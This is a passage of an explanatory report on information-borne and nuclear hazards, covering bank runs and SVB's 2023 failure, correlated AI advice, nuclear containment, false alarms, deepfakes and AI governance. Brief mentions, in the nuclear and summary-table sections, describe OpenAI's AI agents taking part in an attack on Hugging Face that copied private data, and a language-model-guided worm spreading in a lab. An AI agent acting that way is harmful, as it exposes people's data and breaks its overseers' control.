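Banks let customers withdraw deposits at any time, but put most of the money into loans and bonds that pay off years later. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that this mismatch can cause a run even at a bank with sound finances (recounted in Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026, *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*). This can happen because each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do.

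Imagine an invented bank with 100 depositors who have $1,000 each. It keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out $80,000. The loans will be worth $88,000 in a year, but the bank would get only 75 cents on the dollar if it sold them today. Depositors can have $1,000 now or $1,050 in a year, and 20 of them need their money now for ordinary reasons. If only those 20 withdraw, the cash covers them and the loans cover the $84,000 owed to the other 80.

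If more people withdraw, the bank has to sell loans at a loss, which leaves less for everyone who waits.

| Depositors who withdraw today | What each person who waits gets in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1,050 |
| 37 | about $1,001 |
| 50 | $880 |
| 70 | about $489 |
| 80 | nothing |

Once 38 people withdraw, waiting pays less than $1,000, so depositors should withdraw if they expect that many withdrawals and wait if they expect calm. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it. In a full run, the bank raises $80,000, pays the first 80 people in the queue and has nothing for the last 20. The run is a coordination failure because the depositors would have received $104,000 in total if they had all waited.

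Weak finances make a run easier to start. If the loans would sell for only 60 cents on the dollar, waiting stops being worthwhile at 30 withdrawals instead of 38. Later models combine the two causes. Bad news about the bank starts the withdrawals, and fear that other depositors will withdraw adds to them.

### From 8 to 12 March 2023

SVB's assets grew to 3.7 times their size between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, as start-ups deposited money from investors. According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank put much of this money into long-term bonds issued or backed by the government. Such bonds are safe from default, but they lose market value when interest rates rise, because newer bonds pay more.

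Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. At the end of that year, SVB held about $91 billion of bonds that it intended to keep until they matured. Their average duration, a measure of sensitivity to interest rates, was 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point lowered their value by roughly 6.2 percent, or $5.6 billion. Accounting rules let SVB keep these bonds on its balance sheet at their original cost, though it had to disclose the losses.

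About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at similar large banks. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, and many of SVB's customers were companies that held far more than that.

On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares. Another Californian bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it was closing down. Most professional observers had not expected trouble at SVB. A week earlier, only one of the 24 analysts who rated its shares had recommended selling them.

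Customers withdrew nearly 25 percent of SVB's $166 billion in deposits on 9 March, according to California's banking regulator (DFPI, 2023). The bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to the DFPI's closure order. That night and the following morning, SVB told its supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Withdrawals over the two days would then have totaled about 86 percent of its deposits.

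Earlier runs were much slower. In 2008 Washington Mutual lost 10.1 percent of its deposits in 16 days, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*. SVB's customers withdrew money about 40 times as fast, measured as a share of deposits per day.

On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that regulators had closed that day. SVB's customers would have access to all their money on Monday, according to *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023). The guarantee did not cover shareholders. The FDIC, which insures deposits, estimated that month that SVB's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. That is twice the lower mark of $10 billion on Bostrom and Cirkovic's scale, and a five-hundredth of the upper mark of $10 trillion.

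### What Twitter added

According to the Federal Reserve's review, the run was apparently "fueled by social media" and by SVB's close network of investors and technology firms. This is more an informed impression than a finding, because the Federal Reserve limited the review to events up to 8 March, the day before the run.

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tried to measure the effect. They collected 5.4 million tweets posted between January 2020 and 13 March 2023 that mentioned a bank's stock-market symbol. They had no daily data on deposits, so they used the fall in each bank's share price from 1 to 14 March as a stand-in for the severity of its run. In simplified form, they estimated

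share-price change = β × earlier Twitter exposure + effect of bond losses and uninsured deposits + error

The measure of exposure counts tweets posted before the run. A high count during the run might only show that people were talking about a bank whose shares had already fallen.

In the June 2023 draft of their paper, Cookson and colleagues estimated that the third of banks with the most Twitter exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their market value than the others. By the August 2025 revision, they had lowered the estimate to 4.3 points.

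They separated the effect of Twitter activity from that of weak finances in several ways. The difference remained after they accounted for each bank's bond losses and uninsured deposits, and it was larger at banks that had both problems. In the draft, among banks with risky balance sheets, those with the most Twitter activity lost about 30 percent of their value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little activity lost about 15 percent. At the hourly level, a large number of tweets in the previous four hours predicted further losses, even after they accounted for earlier price changes.

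The number of people who saw the tweets seems to have mattered more than whether the tweets were negative. The draft linked negative tweets to immediate falls in share prices, but the revision concludes that attention made weak banks more prone to runs, particularly when people widely shared the tweets, and that negative sentiment did not. This fits the Diamond and Dybvig model, in which a depositor needs to know whether other depositors are about to withdraw their money as well as whether the bank is in trouble.

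Gam and colleagues looked for the same pattern in calmer times, at American banks from 2009 to 2022. They studied "non-core" deposits, mainly large fixed-term deposits and money placed through brokers. These deposits tended to shrink when a bank's profits fell, and the response was 74 percent stronger at the third of banks with the most tweets than at the third with the fewest. Core deposits, which are mostly insured or slow to move, showed no such difference. The effect was just as clear at banks whose finances were easy for outsiders to assess, which suggests that Twitter did more than deliver news about the bank faster.

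Banks that attract tweets may differ in other ways, so Gam and colleagues also studied what happened after Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in November 2017, a change it made for reasons unrelated to banks. Banks that had previously received little attention then got nearly 38 percent more tweets, and their deposits became more than twice as sensitive to profits. This effect looks too large. By the researchers' own estimate of how sensitivity rises with the number of tweets, 38 percent more tweets should have raised it by only about a tenth, so something else may have changed at those banks.

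### Whether weak finances were enough

The opposing explanation is that SVB had large losses and a few nervous depositors with very large accounts, and would have failed even without Twitter. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and described SVB as an outlier in its reliance on uninsured deposits.

The best data on withdrawals support much of this. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of transfers between banks to identify banks that lost unusually large amounts between 9 and 14 March. They found runs on 22 banks, far more than the two that had failed by then. Banks with less capital and more concentrated uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer a run. The value of outgoing payments rose much more than their number, so large depositors were responsible. There was almost no sign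 of ordinary households running.

*Dissecting Depositor Flight*, an FDIC study published in May 2026, followed individual accounts. According to American Banker's *FDIC*, the largest 0.5 percent of depositors held 39 percent of SVB's deposits. Banking Dive reports that 74 percent of these top depositors ran, usually taking all or nearly all of their money. If those who ran held accounts of typical size for the group, they withdrew about 29 percent of SVB's deposits, more than half of what it lost that month.

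There were so few depositors, many of them connected through the same investors, that they could have warned one another by telephone. Electronic wire transfers have also allowed fast, large runs since at least 1984, when depositors fled the Chicago bank Continental Illinois, according to the economist Rose, cited by Cipriani and colleagues.

Their payment data also show a weakness in the Twitter study. Only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 percent suffered a run, so share prices are a poor guide to withdrawals. Cookson and colleagues did find that banks with more Twitter exposure lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023, but quarterly figures cannot show whether the tweets or the withdrawals came first.

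Weak finances only partly explain the runs. Cipriani and colleagues found that many banks with worse balance sheets had no run, and that banks with publicly traded shares were more likely to have one. Most of the withdrawals on Friday 10 March came after the FDIC announced SVB's failure. This timing and the link with publicly traded shares suggest that depositors reacted to news they knew others could see. SVB's bond losses were public well before the run, and the *Financial Times* had written about them on 22 February. The losses made SVB vulnerable, but the announcement of 8 March gave its depositors a reason to act at the same time.

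A study of a large Greek bank, cited by Gam and colleagues, gives one rough estimate of how the two causes combine. It attributed two thirds of the bank's withdrawals to its worsening finances and the rest to changed expectations about other depositors. The share due to finances may have been larger at SVB because its finances were so unusual. Twitter probably made the wider episode worse, but comparisons between banks cannot show whether SVB itself would have survived without it.

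### Why a guarantee helped where correction could not

Cookson and colleagues found clear examples of misinformation during the run. But SVB itself had announced the loss on its bonds and the share sale, and customers who tweeted that they were withdrawing were often telling the truth. Perfect fact-checking would have confirmed the true claims and given the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

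Truthful reassurance has a similar weakness. In the invented bank, "we can pay everyone if you stay calm" is accurate, but it does not help a depositor who doubts that the others will stay calm. A bank in SVB's position depends on depositors keeping their money there, so its condition can look acceptable one day and hopeless the next. This may also be why DFPI's closure order could say that SVB was in sound financial condition before 9 March.

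If the government guarantees $1,050 to every depositor who waits, waiting is the best choice whatever the others do. If depositors believe the guarantee, the run does not start and the guarantee costs the government nothing. In *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, Martin, Puri and Ufier (2022) used daily account balances from a distressed bank and found that deposit insurance reduced withdrawals. According to Banking Dive, fully insured depositors generally did not run in 2023.

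The guarantee of 12 March formally covered only SVB and Signature. The Federal Reserve also offered banks extra loans, which let them pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss. The next day, a Monday, 19 banks suffered runs. Money left throughout the day, so customers had not placed all the orders over the weekend. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed that week and stabilised the next, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO concluded that the government's actions had probably helped, but that nobody can be sure what would have happened without them.

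Much of the damage outside the failed banks was reversible. Depositors had mostly moved their money to the largest banks, so it stayed in the banking system. *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) also documents this shift to the largest banks. By the end of June, the average bank that survived a run had recovered the deposits it lost, though it had to pay higher interest. First Republic, which had lost more than half its deposits, failed on 1 May. A lasting harm is that depositors and bankers may take more risks if they expect another rescue.

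### Many depositors, few advisers

AI could lead depositors to withdraw their money at the same time, even if none of them had heard what the others were doing. If thousands of company treasurers ask the same few language models whether to move their money, they may get the same answer within minutes of the news breaking. Many would then be acting on the same judgement, much as CrowdStrike's customers had their computers crash together because they ran the same software.

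At the invented bank, waiting becomes a mistake once 18 depositors withdraw in addition to the 20 who need cash. If bad news gives each of the other 80 depositors an independent 10 percent chance of leaving, about eight leave on average, and the chance that 18 or more do so is below one in a thousand. If all 80 instead follow one adviser that has a 10 percent chance of recommending withdrawal, the chance of a run is 10 percent. Even an adviser with only 18 of these depositors as clients would be enough to cause a run.

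But a shared adviser can also prevent runs. If depositors are nervous enough that each has a 30 percent chance of leaving, a run happens about 95 percent of the time when they decide independently, but only 30 percent of the time when they all follow one adviser that has a 30 percent chance of telling them to leave. Correlated advice is therefore most dangerous for banks that would otherwise be fairly safe.

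The best-known theoretical work on shared algorithms, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), models firms choosing between job applicants. Each firm can use its own imperfect judgement or a more accurate algorithm that is available to all. The paper shows that every firm may prefer the algorithm, yet the firms can make worse hires overall when all of them use it, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. This can happen without a crisis or sudden shock. The model explains why firms might rely on the same adviser even when this is bad for them collectively, but it does not include depositors or bank runs.

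Experiments with language models give mixed results. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, reports an experiment in which models played a trading game that economists had used to study herding among people. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, which suggests that AI advice could reduce herding. But when the models were explicitly told to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the herd when herding was profitable.

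That second result is more relevant to banks, because depositors do better by joining a run once enough others have joined. But earlier trades in the game are only clues to what the asset is worth, whereas withdrawals from a bank reduce what is left for everyone else, so the game is not a test of bank runs. A closer test would show several models the same news about a bank many times, vary what they are told about other depositors, and record how often they recommend withdrawing. How strongly their answers agree would matter, as well as how cautious they are on average.

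Financial authorities treat the danger as a possibility to prepare for. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, listed correlated market behaviour among the risks of AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly under stress, which would amplify shocks. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a report on how authorities could monitor AI adoption. None of the studies of March 2023 attributes the withdrawals to AI advice.

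The main concern is companies with large uninsured balances, since insured households would have little reason to follow a chatbot's advice to withdraw their money. The risk would grow if these companies let AI agents move money as well as recommend moving it. In 2023 the authorities had two days between closing SVB and announcing the guarantee, and banks were shut for most of that time because it was a weekend. An automated run on a Monday morning could spread to other banks before officials had agreed on what to guarantee.

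## Nuclear weapons: a hazard contained by scarce materials

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, which no computer worm, rumour or bank run has ever done. But nuclear weapons can't copy themselves as a worm can. Each one needs its own supply of fissile material, which hardly anyone can make. Eighty-one years after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one.

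### Why bombs do not spread like software

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and bombs generally use uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. The rest of natural uranium is chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it, and another plant has to extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel.

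Secrecy is a weaker barrier than the scarcity of materials. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) describes bomb designs as comparatively well known. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor, quoted in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), thought plutonium was the only part of a crude bomb that was really hard to get. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, secretly sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The drawings were easy to copy, but the buyers still had to build enrichment plants, and Libya gave up in 2003 without having built one.

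Most of the cost of making nuclear weapons is in getting started. According to Nielsen, the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost over $20 billion in 2023 dollars, while one estimate for a later American bomb is $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. A state that already has the production plants can therefore afford hundreds of bombs. But someone who obtains one bomb cannot use it to make another, as they could with a computer program.

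### Inspection and retaliation

Enrichment plants and reactors stay in one place, so inspectors can visit them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected over 1,400 facilities in a year and reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

However, inspectors can lose track of scarce material, because inspection depends on the host country's consent. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Since the bombing, Iran has let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant but no other facility, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports, and the agency cannot rule out that some of the material has gone elsewhere.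 The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

The threat of retaliation discourages states that already have nuclear weapons from using them. Satellites can detect a missile launch and its origin, so an attacker has to expect a counterattack. Deterrence works best when the weapons have only a few owners, who can be identified and have cities to lose. It would have helped little against NotPetya, because governments took eight months to publicly blame Russia, or in the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. Deterrence also does not prevent a launch by mistake.

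Containment has kept the number of nuclear-armed states small, but not their arsenals. In January 2026 the nine states had about 12,187 warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly count by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that about 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The states had deployed 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

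### How many people a nuclear war could kill

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Estimates for a future war are far higher, and most of the deaths in them come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the effect on crops, livestock and fishing in *Nature Food* in 2022. Three of their six scenarios show the range:

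| War | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 15 kilotons each | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 100 kilotons each | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 100 kilotons each | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that international food trade stops and that each country gives some people the minimum they need to survive and everyone else nothing. Other researchers argue that continued trade and emergency foods could save many of the people who would otherwise starve. A ban on grain exports could be a coordination failure like a bank run, since it would make sense for each government to keep its own harvest if it expected the others to keep theirs.

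Critics also dispute the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons. They found that most of the soot would stay too low to affect the climate for long. Robock and others replied that the simulated area had too little to burn. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has observed a modern city burning after a nuclear attack.

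Nuclear war would be a global catastrophe whichever side of the debate is right. The smallest war in the table would directly kill 27 million people, nearly three times the ten million on Bostrom and Cirkovic's scale, before any deaths from famine. That figure assumes attacks on cities, and a war confined to remote military targets would kill fewer.

### Three false alarms

Scarce material limits who can have a nuclear weapon, but the decision to use one depends on information. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

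On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) considers the potential for such accidents to be as high today as it was during the Cold War.

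On 13 January 2018, a false missile alarm in Hawaii reached the public rather than the people who launch missiles. An employee of the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. The US military knew within minutes that no missile was coming, but a correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones. The agency had prepared a message to announce an attack but had not prepared one to withdraw the alert.

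An invented example shows why the same alarm can be much more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and detects 99 percent of real attacks. The chance that an alarm is real is then

chance of attack that day × 0.99 ÷ total chance of an alarm that day

On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in ten million, an alarm has about one chance in 2,800 of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is 78 percent likely to be real. If a second, independent system that also detects 99 percent of attacks registers nothing, the probability falls to 3.5 percent.

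The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, weeks before the false alarm Petrov faced in September 1983, so his superiors had more reason than usual to expect trouble. A second source of evidence and enough time to consult it protect against false alarms.

### Whether AI-made falsehoods make escalation more likely

An AI-made falsehood can be dangerous without corrupting satellite data. It could convince leaders that the other side is preparing an attack, so that they believe the next false alarm, or it could imitate the second source they would use to check an alarm.

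The security analyst Herb Lin makes a broader version of this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. He points out that language models let more people produce false content because they require much less expertise than older methods. A longer extract, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, adds that fake videos, eyewitness accounts and satellite data would flood analysts with plausible leads they could not safely ignore. According to Drollette's *Introduction* (2026), Lin illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios.

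Falsehoods have entered nuclear politics, in some cases without AI. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, after reading a fake news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan. In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to Drollette, Polina Sinovets argues that Russia spread this story, partly with deepfakes, to justify possible use of a nuclear weapon while its troops were withdrawing from part of Kherson.

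The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows that two nuclear states can fight amid a lot of false content without losing control, though a single crisis that ended well cannot show that the risk is low. Deepfake Watch's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes a coordinated campaign of AI fakes aimed at India since the conflict, including a video of the head of its air force criticising the government. During the conflict, India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, but SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

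Promises to keep a human in charge do not address this danger, because the deception targets that human. According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders would never give up this decision anyway, and that the short time they have to make it is a greater concern. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, but newer missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could reduce this to less than ten.

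Maas, Matteucci and Cooke reach a similar view in a chapter on military AI. They think that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because they are still an expensive way to kill on that scale. They see much more potential for catastrophe in AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems.

Nobody has measured how much AI-made falsehoods raise the chance of nuclear war, and no publicly known case shows one changing a state's nuclear alert. But even a small increase would matter. If they raised the yearly chance of the smallest war in the table by a tenth of a percentage point, expected direct deaths would rise by 27,000 a year. Experiments could test part of the argument by giving teams of officials the same simulated crisis, showing convincing fakes to half the teams, and comparing how often each group escalates.

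### The two kinds of hazard side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Information-borne harm |
|---|---|---|
| Materials needed | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | A computer, phone or transmitter |
| Cost of a copy | Millions of dollars, after billions to get started | Close to zero |
| Number of actors | Nine states | From a single company or radio station to millions of people |
| Inspection | Possible at known sites if the state agrees | Difficult, because code and messages are easy to hide and move |
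| Attribution | Minutes for a missile launch | Days to months, and sometimes never |
| Speed | About half an hour for a missile between continents | Minutes for Slammer, hours for a bank run, years for a hatred |
| Deaths | 27 million directly in a small war, perhaps over 5 billion with famine | About 50,000 by a speculative estimate for RTLM, and no known toll for the computer failures |
| Reversibility | The dead are gone, and cities and harvests take years to recover | Software and deposits often recover within weeks, but deaths and leaked data are permanent |

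The comparison of deaths uses forecasts for nuclear weapons but past cases for information. If it used only past cases for both, the nuclear figure would be the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about two to four times the estimate for RTLM. Nuclear weapons are uniquely dangerous because of the harm existing stockpiles could cause, and there is no equivalent stockpile to count for information-borne harm.

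### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that building one had turned out to be so easy that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard could try to keep this secret, but he would have to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, and each explanation would spread the secret further. The government could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with constant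 surveillance and summary executions for owning banned materials, while in his pessimistic version society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb.

The physics of energy did not rule out cheap nuclear weapons. Nielsen calculates that, at five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000. The difficulty of making the nuclear material protected the world, and that difficulty was not something anyone chose.

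Bostrom generalises this into the hypothesis that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world escapes the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can make states cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

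Bostrom's definition of technology includes ideologies and memes, so a sufficiently destructive piece of information would count. None of the information cases comes close to his threshold for civilizational devastation, which is now about 1.2 billion deaths. Like easy nukes, they take little effort to repeat, but releasing a computer worm does not destroy a city each time. Nielsen proposes the opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world, a "Friendly World" in which nobody ever discovers a technology that makes ruin nearly inevitable. The evidence does not yet favour either possibility, because a world that has not discovered such a technology looks the same in both cases.

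### Sotos's formula for widely held destructive power

Sotos, a physician, tried to calculate how long a civilisation would last if many people could end it. In his model, E actors have the means to destroy civilisation, and each has the same probability P of using it in any year. Civilisation survives *y* years only if none of them does so:

chance of survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this chance to one half gives the median time to disaster. When P is small, it is approximately

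median time = 0.69 ÷ (E × P)

Nine nuclear states with a yearly probability of one in 1,000 each would give a median of 77 years. A million people with a probability of one in ten million each would give only seven years, although each is 10,000 times less likely to act. Both pairs of inputs are invented. Sotos counts only two nuclear actors, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because he doubts that any other leader could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. With a yearly probability of one in 1,000 each, two actors would give a median of 347 years.

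He was mainly worried about biotechnology. As a rough guide to how many people might one day have the necessary skills, he counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. If 10,000 people could end civilisation and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year, the median time to disaster would be about 690 years, but there would be a 1 percent chance of disaster within the first ten. He stresses such early dates because a society needs time to develop defences.

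The model assumes that actors decide independently. When the hazard is information, they often don't, because one successful attack shows others that the method works and may give them the tool. Such copying would raise P over time and bring disaster sooner.

Uncertainty about P raises the chance of survival if everyone shares the same P. Sotos claims that letting P vary around its average can only lower that chance, which is right if some people are more dangerous than others. But suppose a million people use one AI model, and its safeguards are equally likely to hold for everyone, so that P is zero, or fail for everyone, so that P is two in ten million. The average is still one in ten million, but the chance of surviving seven years rises from 50 to 62 percent. As in any monoculture, the danger is concentrated in the case where the safeguards fail for everyone.

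Assuming that the first use always destroys civilisation matters even more when the model is applied to information. NotPetya, Slammer and the Hugging Face attack all happened, and people repaired most of the damage and changed their defences. If only a fraction *q* of attacks is catastrophic, the median becomes

median time = 0.69 ÷ (E × P × q)

If a million actors each have a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year, an attack happens about every ten years. If only one attack in 1,000 is catastrophic, rather than every attack, the median time to disaster rises from seven years to about 6,900. A thousand small attacks would also give defenders many chances to learn, which could lower *q* further unless attackers learned faster.

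So the formula is most useful for technologies like the one Bostrom imagined, where a single use is disastrous. For software and messages, the result depends almost entirely on *q*, which the formula leaves out and nobody knows. Sotos suggests two ways *q* could be high. He notes that designed software is probably less diverse than living things, which would make it easier to engineer an epidemic of malicious software against a civilisation of machines. He also argues that a society's ability to make decisions is a target, because a defence is useless if nobody decides to use it in time.

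### Whether to govern AI like nuclear technology

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. The case for this is that training the largest models takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are scarce because few companies can make them, and data centres that are hard to hide.

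Controls on AI are weakest after training. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. He concludes that treaties like those for arms control may be too slow. The Toronto worm already used a public model. Inspectors could in principle count the world's roughly 12,187 warheads, but they have no way to count every copy of a model's weights.

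The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to the comparison for another reason. It argues that treating AI like a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, when the harms look more like nuclear winter, with disruption spreading through many systems in uncertain ways. NotPetya was closer to that pattern than to an explosion, since profits also fell among its victims' customers.

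The best-known case against nuclear-style control of AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. They also think the limits would do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and creating a monoculture in which everyone depends on a few models.

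Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whoever causes it. One example is countering AI-driven hacking by using the same AI to find and fix flaws first. To counter fraudulent emails, they would rather improve filters and other protections for recipients than try to build a model that can never write one, because a criminal's request for a marketing email can look the same as a legitimate one. They also favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. For accidents, they consider nuclear power a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because a badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, which gives that country a reason to be careful.

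The earlier cases mostly support them. Banks with insured depositors, companies with several suppliers and networks with internal barriers all fared better, and none of these protections required knowing who would cause the trouble. But resilience takes time to build and has to reach everyone. Many television boxes will never get a patch, and Hawaii had no message ready to cancel its alert.

Restricting access can provide some of that time. If small models catch up with large ones as quickly as Zhou and Freeman forecast, the delay might be only months for some skills. That would still be useful if defenders used it to fix the flaws that the restricted model had found.

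Much of the dispute depends on how bad a single failure can be. If people can survive the first attack and learn from it, resilience is the better approach, because it also works against attackers whom no licence would have stopped. If the first attack could kill hundreds of millions, recovery is a poor plan and the case for restricting access is strong, even if the restrictions are imperfect. Bostrom argues that a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make would need ubiquitous surveillance, which risks tyranny. Governments could restrict the few AI capabilities that might make one attack irreversible and rely on resilience for phishing, propaganda and most computer worms.

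## What the cases share, where they differ and whether they could add up to a catastrophe

None of the seven information-borne cases came close to ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses. The table has nine rows because the cases on software updates and mass violence each cover two events.

| Event | What spread | Channel | Reach | Speed | Loss | What stopped it | What could be repaired |
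|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Destructive code | Updates to a tax program, then company networks | Most companies in Ukraine and foreign firms linked to them | At least 65 countries by the next day | Several billion dollars, perhaps 10 billion | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their machines | Machines, but only data with clean copies |
| CrowdStrike outage | A faulty file | Automatic security updates | 8.5 million machines | 78 minutes | $1 billion to $5.4 billion | CrowdStrike withdrew the file and customers deleted it | Nearly everything, mostly within days |
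| Laboratory worms | A program guided by a language model | Flaws and setup mistakes | 33 machines in the Toronto test | Half the network in about five days | None outside the laboratory | The end of each test | No outside damage to repair |
| Hugging Face attack | Login details and a way in | A shared software store | About 1,200 AI agents | From 20 to over 90 percent taking part within hours | Private data, with no dollar estimate | An unidentified process, then Hugging Face's lockout | Systems and logins, but not the copied data |
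| RTLM in Rwanda | Calls to kill, with official approval | FM radio | About 1.45 million people | About 100 days | About 50,000 deaths, by a speculative estimate | The rebels' victory | Not the deaths |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Hatred of the Rohingya | Posts and messages | About 18 million users | Years | An unknown share of some 10,000 deaths | Facebook removed army accounts a year late | Not the deaths |
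| AI persuasion experiments | Arguments, true and false | Text conversations | 76,977 people in the largest study | About 12 points in nine minutes | None measured | The end of the conversation | Opinions mostly drifted back within months |
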